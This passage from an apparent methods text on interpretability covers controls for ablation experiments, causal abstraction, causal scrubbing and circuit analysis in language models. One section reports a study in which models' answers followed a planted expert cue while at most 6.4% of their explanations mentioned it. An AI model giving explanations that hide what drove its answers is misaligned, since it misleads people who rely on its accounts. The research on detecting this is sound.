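To judge whether the excess could be luck, the researcher counts how many null effects are at least as large as the real one. Only the last is, so

$$p = \frac{1 + 1}{1 + 20} = 0.095$$

Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the real reset as one of the 21 results. If the real reset were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any rank among them, so it would come first or second about 9.5% of the time. The excess is therefore sizeable, but the evidence that it is more than chance is weak. Even if all the null effects had been smaller than 0.80, the p-value would have been $1/21$, or 0.048, the lowest that 20 draws can give.

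### Random components of the same kind

A researcher who has selected several components can also compare them with randomly chosen ones. The random set should match them in number, kind and layer, and have activations of similar size. This tests whether almost any components from that part of the network would have given the same result.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this control to study whether a model draws on what caused its answer when it explains that answer. The experiments added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue increased how often the model chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but at most 6.4% of the explanations mentioned the cue.

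In preliminary work with a different cue, the 24 highest-ranked of 476 components restored 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components matched for layer and kind. When Eftekharizadeh measured the effect over the whole sequence instead of at one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

A randomly chosen component may itself contribute to the task, which makes it a poor baseline. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task contains 26 of the 144 heads, so a randomly chosen head has an 18% chance of belonging to it. Drawing many random sets shows how much this affects the baseline. Excluding influential components from those sets after seeing their effects would bias the comparison, because the set being tested would then look special regardless of its own effect.

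### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

Directions in activation space need stricter controls, because a fitting procedure can find an influential direction even if the labels mean nothing. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that tracked which option the cue had named, and erased them from an activation $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v\rangle v$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the component of $h$ along it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted effects of the cued options accounted for about 95% of the variation between paired activations. Erasing the corresponding direction shifted the model's explanation 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. This effect was clearly above zero.

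Eftekharizadeh compared erasing the fitted direction with two nulls. The *covariance-matched null* erases a direction drawn at random from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as natural activations. This is fairer than using a completely random direction, along which there may be almost nothing to erase. The null tests whether erasing any direction in which the activations typically vary would have the same effect. For the *shuffled-label null*, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels in the training examples and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. This tests whether the effect depends on the labels being correct.

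The real direction had a larger effect than the covariance-matched one in all three repetitions. But the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of it did not require the correct labels. The covariance-matched null alone would have supported the wrong conclusion.

Erasing a unit direction $v$ changes the activation by $|\langle h, v\rangle|$, so edits along different unit directions can differ in size. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the edit sizes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled-label edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so that comparison was fair. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the activation's value along the cue direction passed every preset test, but the real edits were about three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and 12 times as large as the covariance-matched ones. The real edits may therefore have had a larger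 effect than the nulls because they were larger.

In these experiments, the original cue agreed with the answer the model was explaining and the changed cue contradicted it, so the correct labels also coincided with whether the cue and answer agreed. An effect that survives the shuffled-label null could therefore reflect this disagreement rather than the particular option the cue named.

Shan's wrong-operation control works in a similar way, by replacing the relevant difference with one that the same procedure produced for other operations. For the one combination of prompt wording, symbols and operations that passed every test, the results were:

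| Added to the activation | Share of the full change in answer |
|---|---|
| Difference for the right operations | 0.554 |
| Difference for wrong operations | 0.287 |
| Random direction | 0.034 |
| Nothing | 0 |

About 94% of the effect seems specific to the operation when compared with random directions alone, but only 48% does when compared with the wrong operations. The rest could come from something that all the differences share, such as a general signal to change the answer.

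### Checking what the reset changed

A *manipulation check* tests whether the reset changed the intended information and left other information alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) presents one for BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the missing verb has to agree with the singular "boy", not the plural "keys". An intervention might try to change the model's representation of the subject from singular to plural without changing its representation of "keys".

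The researchers trained *validation probes*, classifiers that estimate each noun's grammatical number from the activation. They kept the probes' data separate from the data used to design the interventions, and balanced the probes' data so that one noun's number didn't predict the other's. Otherwise a probe for the subject might have relied partly on the second noun.

*Completeness* $c$ measures how closely the probe's output matches the intended result, and *selectivity* $s$ measures how little the reset changed a property that it should have left alone:

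$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P_Z, P^*_Z), \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{Z'}, P_{Z'})}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{2cs}{c+s}$$

$\hat P_Z$ is the probe's estimate for the target property after the reset, and $P^*_Z$ is the intended result. $P_{Z'}$ and $\hat P_{Z'}$ are the estimates for the other property before and after the reset. For a property with two values, the distance $\delta$ is the difference between two probabilities, and $m$ is the largest possible difference. If the aim is to remove information, the intended result is 50/50 and the researchers rescale $c$ to run from 0 to 1. *Reliability* $R$ combines the two scores, so an intervention that changes nothing does not score well just for being selective.

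In an invented example, the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.90 for the subject after the reset, so completeness is 0.90. If the probability that the other noun is plural drops from 0.95 to 0.75, selectivity is $1 - 0.20/0.95 = 0.79$, and reliability is 0.84.

Canby and colleagues compared six intervention methods and found that none was reliable in every layer. Methods that removed a property were far less reliable than those that replaced it with the opposite value. Linear methods worked better in later layers, and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. More reliable methods also changed the model's behaviour more. A weak effect in one layer may therefore mean the method worked badly there, so comparing layers requires a reliability score for each.

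The check covers only information that a probe can detect, and a reset may change that information while leaving another copy for later layers to use. Selectivity is also tested only for properties that have a trained probe, and in this experiment the only such property was the number of the second noun.

### A case where the effect should appear

A null result means little if the method could not have detected an effect. In a *positive control*, the researcher applies the same method where there is good reason to expect an effect. Kousar and Zia froze the settings by which MambaVision's Mamba layers adapt to their input. Freezing them in a single layer reduced accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. They needed a positive control to tell whether the model hardly used this adaptation or the freezing did not work.

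One control used the same code on a small Mamba language model given random sequences, each shown twice in a row. The model can predict the second copy only by using the first. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was normally 5.81 lower on the second copy than on the first. Freezing either the settings that control what a layer stores or those that control what it reads out reduced this difference to between 0.23 and 0.46. The method can therefore detect a model's use of earlier input when a task depends on it.

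They also needed a positive control for their size-matched null, because a test that never showed a difference between real and shuffled resets would be useless. In two image classifiers without Mamba layers, they found significant differences in seven of 12 blocks for DeiT-Small and eight of 12 for Swin-T. The real resets did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled ones.

But resets also did much more damage in these models, averaging 2.1 points in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T, compared with 0.34 in the smallest MambaVision model. The difference between real and shuffled resets was typically 0.20 of the damage in that model, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. Losing any one MambaVision block does little harm, but by this measure the blocks are not unusually empty of content compared with Swin-T's.

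A method that passes a positive control with a large effect may still miss a small one. Eftekharizadeh's ranking of components worked well on the cue's strong effect on answers, but failed both of its preset sensitivity tests when applied to explanations.

### An unrelated task

We can learn little about any one task from a reset that damages everything. Researchers therefore measure the reset's effect on a second task that should not need the component. The repeated sequences include such a task, because predicting the first occurrence of a sequence requires no copying. Freezing either the storage or the read-out settings left the loss on the first occurrence at 12.6 to 12.8, close to the normal 12.75. Freezing all the settings together also did general damage, raising that loss to between 13.3 and 15.1.

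The comparison can mislead if the tasks differ in other ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, examined the claim that early layers matter especially for mathematics. They disturbed the first or last third of a model's layers by moving each output 20% of the way towards its average. They then measured the loss of accuracy $D$ on solutions to maths problems and on Wikipedia text:

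$$\text{CAI} = [D_{early}(\text{maths}) - D_{early}(\text{Wiki})] - [D_{late}(\text{maths}) - D_{late}(\text{Wiki})]$$

A positive value would usually suggest that early layers specialise in mathematics. When the models had to predict the token three places ahead, the results were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| All tokens, disturbances of equal size | +0.027 | +0.040 | +0.040 |
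| Spaces and line breaks excluded | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

Making the disturbances equally large for both kinds of text hardly changed the result, but excluding whitespace targets reversed it in every model. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70–91% of positions in the maths solutions, whatever the correct token was. When the correct token was whitespace, accuracy rose from about 2% to 79–95%. Whitespace makes up 8–10% of the maths tokens but less than 3% of the Wikipedia tokens. The late disturbance therefore raised the maths score by accident, and the subtraction made this look like evidence for early layers.

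Li and colleagues found another misleading difference when the models predicted the next token. The undisturbed Qwen model got 88% of the content words right in the maths solutions and 39% in Wikipedia, so it had many more correct answers to lose in the maths solutions. When the researchers matched the two texts for the proportion of words the model normally gets right, the apparent specialisation for content words was no longer distinguishable from zero in any of five models. An unrelated task is therefore a good control only if its outputs and its accuracy before the reset are similar to those of the task being tested.

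### Graded strength

A researcher can move the component only part of the way to its reset value. Trying several strengths shows whether the conclusion depends on one arbitrary choice and whether the effect appears only past some threshold. Take the earlier toy model with $Y = W - 3\max(0, 2 - Z)$, in which $Z$ normally lies between 3 and 5. Starting from $Z = 4$, moving a quarter or half of the way to zero has no effect. At three-quarters of the way, $Y$ falls by 3, and at zero it falls by 6. The effect begins only after $Z$ has left its normal range, which a single reset to zero would not reveal.

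Strength can even change the sign of a result. In one set of tests, Li and colleagues moved activations towards those from another text and scored the next token:

| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.087 | +0.013 | +0.024 |
| 10% | +0.101 | −0.031 | −0.053 |
| 15% | +0.010 | +0.025 | +0.021 |

All nine values differ reliably from zero. A study that used only the 10% strength would have reached opposite conclusions about Qwen and the other two models.

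An artefact can also increase smoothly with the strength of the intervention. With the first method, which moved activations towards their average, the misleading whitespace result in Qwen rose from 0.05 at a strength of 10% to 0.52 at 20% and 0.90 at 40%.

### Searching first and testing afterwards

All these comparisons assume that the researcher chose the component before seeing its effect. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads differs in effect from its matched random changes, and a researcher tests each head against 20 draws. By chance, about $144/21 \approx 7$ heads will have a larger effect than all 20 of their draws, which gives each a p-value of $1/21 \approx 0.048$. Reporting only the strongest of these would make a chance result look convincing.

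One remedy is to correct for the number of tests. Under the Bonferroni correction, the strictest common method, each head would need a p-value of at most $0.05/144$, or about 0.00035. Reaching that threshold takes at least 2,879 null draws per head instead of 20. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on.

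The other remedy is to choose the component on one set of data and test it on another. This also corrects the estimated effect size, which tends to be too high when a component is chosen for its large effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing Eftekharizadeh's cue direction had an effect of +0.0018 on the data used to select the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the estimate was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

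Shan used both remedies. The study covered 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbols and operations, all fixed in advance. Five passed on the first set of data and three on the second, but only one passed on both. For that combination, Shan calculated how often an effect this large would arise if each of the 16 inputs had an effect of random sign. In the weakest of the 12 required comparisons, this happened in 13 of the 65,536 possible sign patterns, a p-value of 0.0002. This was the second smallest of the 36 p-values, so Holm's method multiplied it by 35, giving 0.007.

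This strongly protects against having picked a lucky result, but it covers only one combination in one model. Shan worked alone and recorded the plan privately instead of in a public registry. Rerunning the chosen combination with different software gave identical effect estimates, which helps verify the code but adds no independent data.

### Equal size, unequal disruption

Size-matched nulls have a basic weakness, because networks are much more sensitive in some directions than in others. If $Y = 5h_1 + 0.1h_2$, a change of length 1 can alter the output by 5 or by 0.1. More generally, the effect of a small change $\Delta$ is approximately

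$$\Delta Y \approx g \cdot \Delta = \lVert g \rVert\,\lVert \Delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the direction in which the output rises fastest and $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\Delta$. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a $\cos\theta$ of about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, or $1/64$ when $d$ is 4,096. Random directions are therefore an easy null to beat when the outcome is a contrast between two particular answers. This may be why they had so little effect in Shan's experiment, while the difference for the wrong operations had a considerable one.

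A null can also be too harsh. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real reset lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while the shuffled change lowered it by 10.1. Shuffling can put large values into entries that are normally small, which the next layer may handle badly. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second null for MambaVision that randomly flips the sign of each entry but keeps its size. It gave almost the same average result as shuffling, so the harshness of shuffling probably does not explain their main finding. But sign-flipping leaves about half of the entries as they were in the real reset, which makes it a weaker comparison.

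A researcher could scale each random change until it altered the next layer as much as the reset did. This would seem fairer, but it could hide the effect under study, because losing an important component should change the next layer more than an arbitrary disturbance would.

If resetting a component changes the output more than random perturbations of the same size do, the network may use what the component computed, or the reset may have moved the activation in a direction to which the network is unusually sensitive. Replacing the component's value with its value on a chosen input helps distinguish these explanations, because only the first predicts which answer the network should switch to.

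## From a controlled effect to a claim about organisation

An effect can be exact, repeatable and specific, and still suggest the wrong picture of a system. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this on the MOS 6502 processor in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. In a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games.

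These results would pass most of the controls described so far. The simulation is deterministic, so a sham reset would have no effect, and the same lesion would stop the same game every time. But the results would not justify calling any transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor". Engineers know that the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and that none is specific to a game. Presumably, lesioning a transistor stops only Donkey Kong because that game relies on an operation that the other two can start without.

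Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and expect it would not carry over to other games. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip did only one thing, such as repeating the same calculation at every step. An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, has a similar moral. A neuropsychologist collects computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with a faulty display all have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the computer produces a picture.

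### Testing a whole hypothesis

One response is to test a complete account of the computation instead of one part of it. The researcher writes the account as a small algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Take the task of comparing two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm records whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), records whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$. The following network, adapted from an example by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, does the task for four inputs that are each 0 or 1:

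$$D_1 = |x_1 - x_2|, \qquad D_2 = |x_3 - x_4|, \qquad y = \max\big(0,\ |D_1 - D_2| - 0.99(D_1 + D_2)\big)$$

It answers "yes" when $y = 0$. The hypothesis is that $D_1$ plays the part of $B_1$ and $D_2$ the part of $B_2$.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ and the answer is "no". An *interchange intervention* copies $D_1$ from a run on another input, say (0, 1, 0, 0), where the first pair differs. Now $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 1, $y$ is 0, and the answer becomes "yes". Changing $B_1$ from "match" to "differ" in the algorithm also gives "yes", so the network and the algorithm agree. With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 swaps of $D_1$, another 256 of $D_2$, and more in which both change, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

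*Causal abstraction* is the theory behind such tests. If $L$ is the network and $H$ the algorithm, the requirement is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in a stated set. Here $L_i$ is the network under the intervention, $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as making the matching change to the algorithm and running it.

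This test is much harder to pass by accident than a single ablation, because every swap has to produce the particular answer that the algorithm gives.

However, agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Geiger and colleagues describe a program for the same task that stores $B_1$ but not $B_2$, because it computes the answer directly from all four inputs. One can still recover $B_2$ by comparing $B_1$ with the answer, and with a complicated enough translation this program counts as implementing the original algorithm. But "setting $B_2$" then means replacing the rule that computes the answer, since there is no stored value to overwrite. Many people would deny that such a program works by comparing the second pair first.

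### Causal scrubbing and errors that cancel

An interchange intervention leaves everything outside the chosen variable at its original value, so it does not test the claim that nothing else matters. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does test it. For the network that compares pairs, it would go roughly like this:

1. Choose an input. Replace $D_1$ with its value on a random input whose first pair has the same relation, and treat $D_2$ in the same way.
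2. Replace every component to which the hypothesis gives no role with its value on a random input.
3. Let the network compute its answer, repeat this for many inputs, and compare average performance with that of the untouched network.

If the hypothesis is right, none of these replacements should affect performance. If the network also uses something the researcher left out, performance should usually fall.

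It need not fall, though, because errors on different inputs can cancel. Suppose a network's support for the right answer is $m = 1 + 2u$, where $u$ is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. The network is right when $m$ is positive, so $u$ alone determines which inputs it gets right. A researcher wrongly claims that $u$ is irrelevant and resamples it:

| Original $u$ | Resampled $u$ | $m$ before | $m$ after |
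|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1** |

Resampling leaves average support at 1 and accuracy at 50%. The average loss also stays the same, because the resampled values have the same distribution as the originals. Yet the network changes its answer in half of the runs. Comparing each run with the original run on the same input reveals the mistake, since $m$ moves by an average of 2.

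Effects can also cancel within a single run. If $y = s + p - q$, and $p$ always equals $q$, then replacing both with their values from the same other input leaves $y$ unchanged. The two components appear to have no effect, although $q$ always cancels $p$. Replacing them with values from different inputs would reveal this, but it would also create a combination that no input produces. Running both tests is more informative than running either alone.

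### Maps that can fit any algorithm

In a trained network, researchers first have to find a map from activations to variables, such as the rotation that distributed alignment search learns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that it can then align any network with any algorithm for the task, provided that:

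- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can carry out the algorithm itself. An activation identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the variable from that input and place it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the map can send the new combination to an activation that gives the required output.

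The assumptions are fairly mild. The researchers show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, and they acknowledge that the third can fail in theory. The proof does not cover a network that cannot do the task, because of the fifth assumption.

Their experiments on the Mary-and-John task used an algorithm with one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps gave near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy in randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, although only the two larger sizes can learn the task. In the largest model, which begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000, the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of a rotation followed the model's ability more closely.

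Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They reply that a map can establish implementation in a minimal sense without giving a good explanation, and that a good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on untested inputs. They add that the maps were hard to learn, but this was true of only one of the algorithms, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small in that case.

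Experiments support the demand for generalisation. The flexible map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences. The near-perfect results also came from held-out data, but with names that had appeared in training. An untrained network would therefore have passed a test that split the sentences at random. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that should not matter if the claim is true. Fitting the same map to an untrained copy of the network is a useful further control.

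Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron $g$, which is +1 for a masculine subject and −1 for a feminine one and has no outgoing connections. Another direction, $n$, makes the next verb singular when its value is positive and plural when it is negative. The model's state can be described by $g$ and $n - g$ instead of $g$ and $n$. For a masculine singular subject with $n = 1$, these values are 1 and 0. Copying $g = -1$ from a sentence with a feminine subject while keeping $n - g$ at 0 changes $n$ to −1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, although $g$ cannot affect the verb.

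The researchers then found a map with this effect in a real model, Pythia-1B. They call the result a *parasite feature*. One direction distinguishes the inputs, an unrelated direction steers the output, and the map joins the two. Unlike a dormant pathway, the steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs. The altered activation may therefore resemble one that the model reaches on its own, so a check for unusual activity could miss it.

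Addition could mislead readers more easily than the gender example, since nobody believes that English verbs agree with gender. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so one must be carried to the tens. The MIB benchmark includes this carry as a variable that a model might plausibly represent, but rotations had failed to locate it in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter, Yao and colleagues succeeded with a slightly more flexible map, which follows the rotation with a linear transformation of two coordinates. Swapping one coordinate then changed the tens digit as the algorithm requires.

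Removing both coordinates, however, only reduced addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions. If the model had no other source for the carry, accuracy should have fallen much further, since 45 of the 100 pairs of ones digits require one. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage. They also used the same distinction between inputs to make the model add or subtract numbers other than 10, which would be odd if they had found the carry itself.

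### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a hypothesis that passes every test may have rivals that pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate hypothesis. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can calculate XOR as "$a$ or $b$, but not both", or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

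The researchers first started from the network, listing every circuit that gave the right answers by itself and then looking for logical operations that matched each circuit's neurons. They found many perfect circuits, each with several valid interpretations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables when values were swapped. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, each in several places in the network.

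If a network contains two routes to an answer, two circuits can each be sufficient to produce it. Both findings are then true, but it is a mistake to call either one *the* circuit. The findings do conflict when the same neurons support two different algorithms equally well, because the tests cannot show what those neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether to require a unique explanation, or only one that predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. The weaker requirement may be enough for an engineer, but a claim about normal organisation requires evidence that rules out the rival explanation.

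In language models, the variety can come from the search procedure. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models a simple copying task, in which the model must predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automatic method that repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest effects produced 75 circuits. These differed systematically, and those for rare tokens were larger.

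Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most ranges gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one range also produced different circuits, so the method seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of connections. Differences between the circuits for rare and common tokens therefore may not mean that the models copy those tokens differently.

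To show that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the method found different circuits that did different things. The null result for copying is still limited, because the tests could miss advantages below about one to three percentage points and did not examine separate token positions or features within a component.

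The game-specific transistors have not been checked by testing each circuit on every condition. If a transistor is part of an adder, removing it should also disrupt any other program that uses the adder.

Evaluations often keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

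### Finding a fact and editing it

If an experiment has correctly located a function, one might expect that changing the network there would change the function. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this for facts. Earlier editing methods had changed weights in the MLP layers that causal tracing picked out. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is largest.

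Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers of GPT-J and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone predicted success much better, and adding the tracing result improved the prediction very little. They tried several other definitions of editing and found a relation, a weak one, for only one of them.

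The result shows that a layer is not necessarily the one to edit just because restoring it recovers the fact. This does not prove that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing locates information on its way through the network, whereas an edit changes weights and can succeed by overriding the fact at a later layer or by creating a new route, as in Makelov and colleagues' argument.

Later work suggests that a component's role can be a better guide to where to edit than the size of its effect on the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) compared editing components selected for their effect on the output with editing components that look up facts about a subject. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question changed form, and they made the old facts harder for the models to relearn.

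The reverse inference, that a behaviour is located where an edit succeeds in changing it, is also unsafe. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), found that well-optimised edits to randomly chosen attention heads could work about as well as edits to heads selected by a localisation method.

### Systems with known answers

Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods first on complex systems that people already understand. Transformers compiled from known programs serve this purpose in interpretability. The researcher knows which connections carry the computation and can count how many a method misses or wrongly includes. A method that fails on such a network has a clear fault, but success is weaker evidence that it will work on trained models, where components interact much more.

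Small trained transformers, such as those that follow two rules, are more realistic. But we can't tell from their training which components carry out each rule, so Bayat Makou and colleagues had to establish this by ablation. They could check one kind of intervention against another, which is useful but weaker than checking an intervention against a known design.

MIB, which uses trained language models, can show which method finds the smallest faithful circuit, or the direction whose swaps best match a given algorithm. But most of its models have no independent record of the true mechanism, so a method could score well without finding it. For the carry in addition, for example, a method that finds the parasite feature would score higher than one restricted to rotations, even though the model seems hardly to depend on the directions the first method finds. Adding the ablation test to the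 benchmark would penalise this particular error.

### Roles and the organisation among them

Hu and colleagues argue that a list of components with proven effects is still not a mechanism. They separate three questions that researchers often assume one intervention answers: whether the network uses the information a component carries, what operation the component performs, and how the components that perform these operations depend on each other.

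To establish a component's role, they advise researchers to state the operation beforehand and work out what else should follow from it. A hypothesis about a component should specify where and when its effect appears, which later values change, and which stay the same. For example, the hypothesis that a transistor carries a digit in an adder predicts particular wrong sums in any program, whereas "this transistor is for Donkey Kong" gives no such predictions.

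Knowing the role of every component may not be enough to determine how a network is organised. In the two toy networks here, the input $s$ is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and $a$ copies $s$. In the chain, $b$ copies $a$ and the output is $b$. In the parallel network, $b$ copies $s$ directly and the output is 1 only if both $a$ and $b$ are 1.

| Intervention | Chain | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
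| Set $a$ to 0 in the clean run | output 0 | output 0 |
| Set $b$ to 0 in the clean run | output 0 | output 0 |
| Set both to 0 in the clean run | output 0 | output 0 |
| Set $a$ to 0 in the clean run and read $b$ | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ |
| Set $b$ to 1 in the corrupted run | output 1 | output 0 |

No ablation distinguishes the networks if the researcher looks only at the output. The researcher can distinguish them by reading $b$ after resetting $a$, or by restoring $b$ alone. As evidence of organisation, Hu and colleagues want interventions like these on particular components or paths, combined with measurements of intermediate values. They take as their model the mouse experiment that silenced one or both halves of a motor area.

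They also treat the choice of component as a hypothesis. A transistor may be the wrong unit for explaining a game, and an adder may be a better one. They note that an algorithm in a language model can remain fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. Describing the algorithm in terms of individual heads would miss that stability.

The argument relies on parallels with neuroscience and on selected examples, and the paper gives no rule for how much evidence each step needs. In practice, the paper is mainly useful for making researchers say which claim an experiment supports.

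### A graded list of claims

The table below lists claims from weakest to strongest. The last column gives a case that meets most of the requirements for its row.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This reset changes the output | A measured effect for a stated reset value, set of inputs and measure; a sham reset with no effect | Removing one transistor stops Donkey Kong |
| The effect exceeds that of an arbitrary change | Many size-matched changes; a component chosen on separate data or a correction for the search | Block L3B3 in MambaVision |
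| The network uses this information from the component | Swaps between inputs that differ only in that information and move the answer as predicted; checks for dormant pathways and parasite features | The position signal in the Mary-and-John task |
| The component performs this operation | Predictions, confirmed on new inputs, about which later values change and which do not; evidence from weights or attention that involves no reset | The Name Mover Heads |
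| These components are enough for the behaviour | The circuit alone gives the network's answers input by input, with only its own connections intact | The copying circuits in Pythia |
| The components depend on each other in this way | Resets of paths and of several components together; measurements of the values in between | The two halves of the mouse's motor area |
| The network normally computes the answer this way | A full algorithm that matches under swaps and scrubbing, run by run; a simple map that fails on an untrained network; success on new kinds of input; rival algorithms that fail | The hand-built network that compares pairs |

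The claims in these rows do not strictly build on one another. A circuit can be shown to be sufficient before anyone knows what its parts do, and a component can be part of the normal computation even if resetting it alone changes nothing because another component substitutes for it perfectly. The last claim also needs a stated range of inputs, because a network may compute the same kind of answer differently on other inputs.
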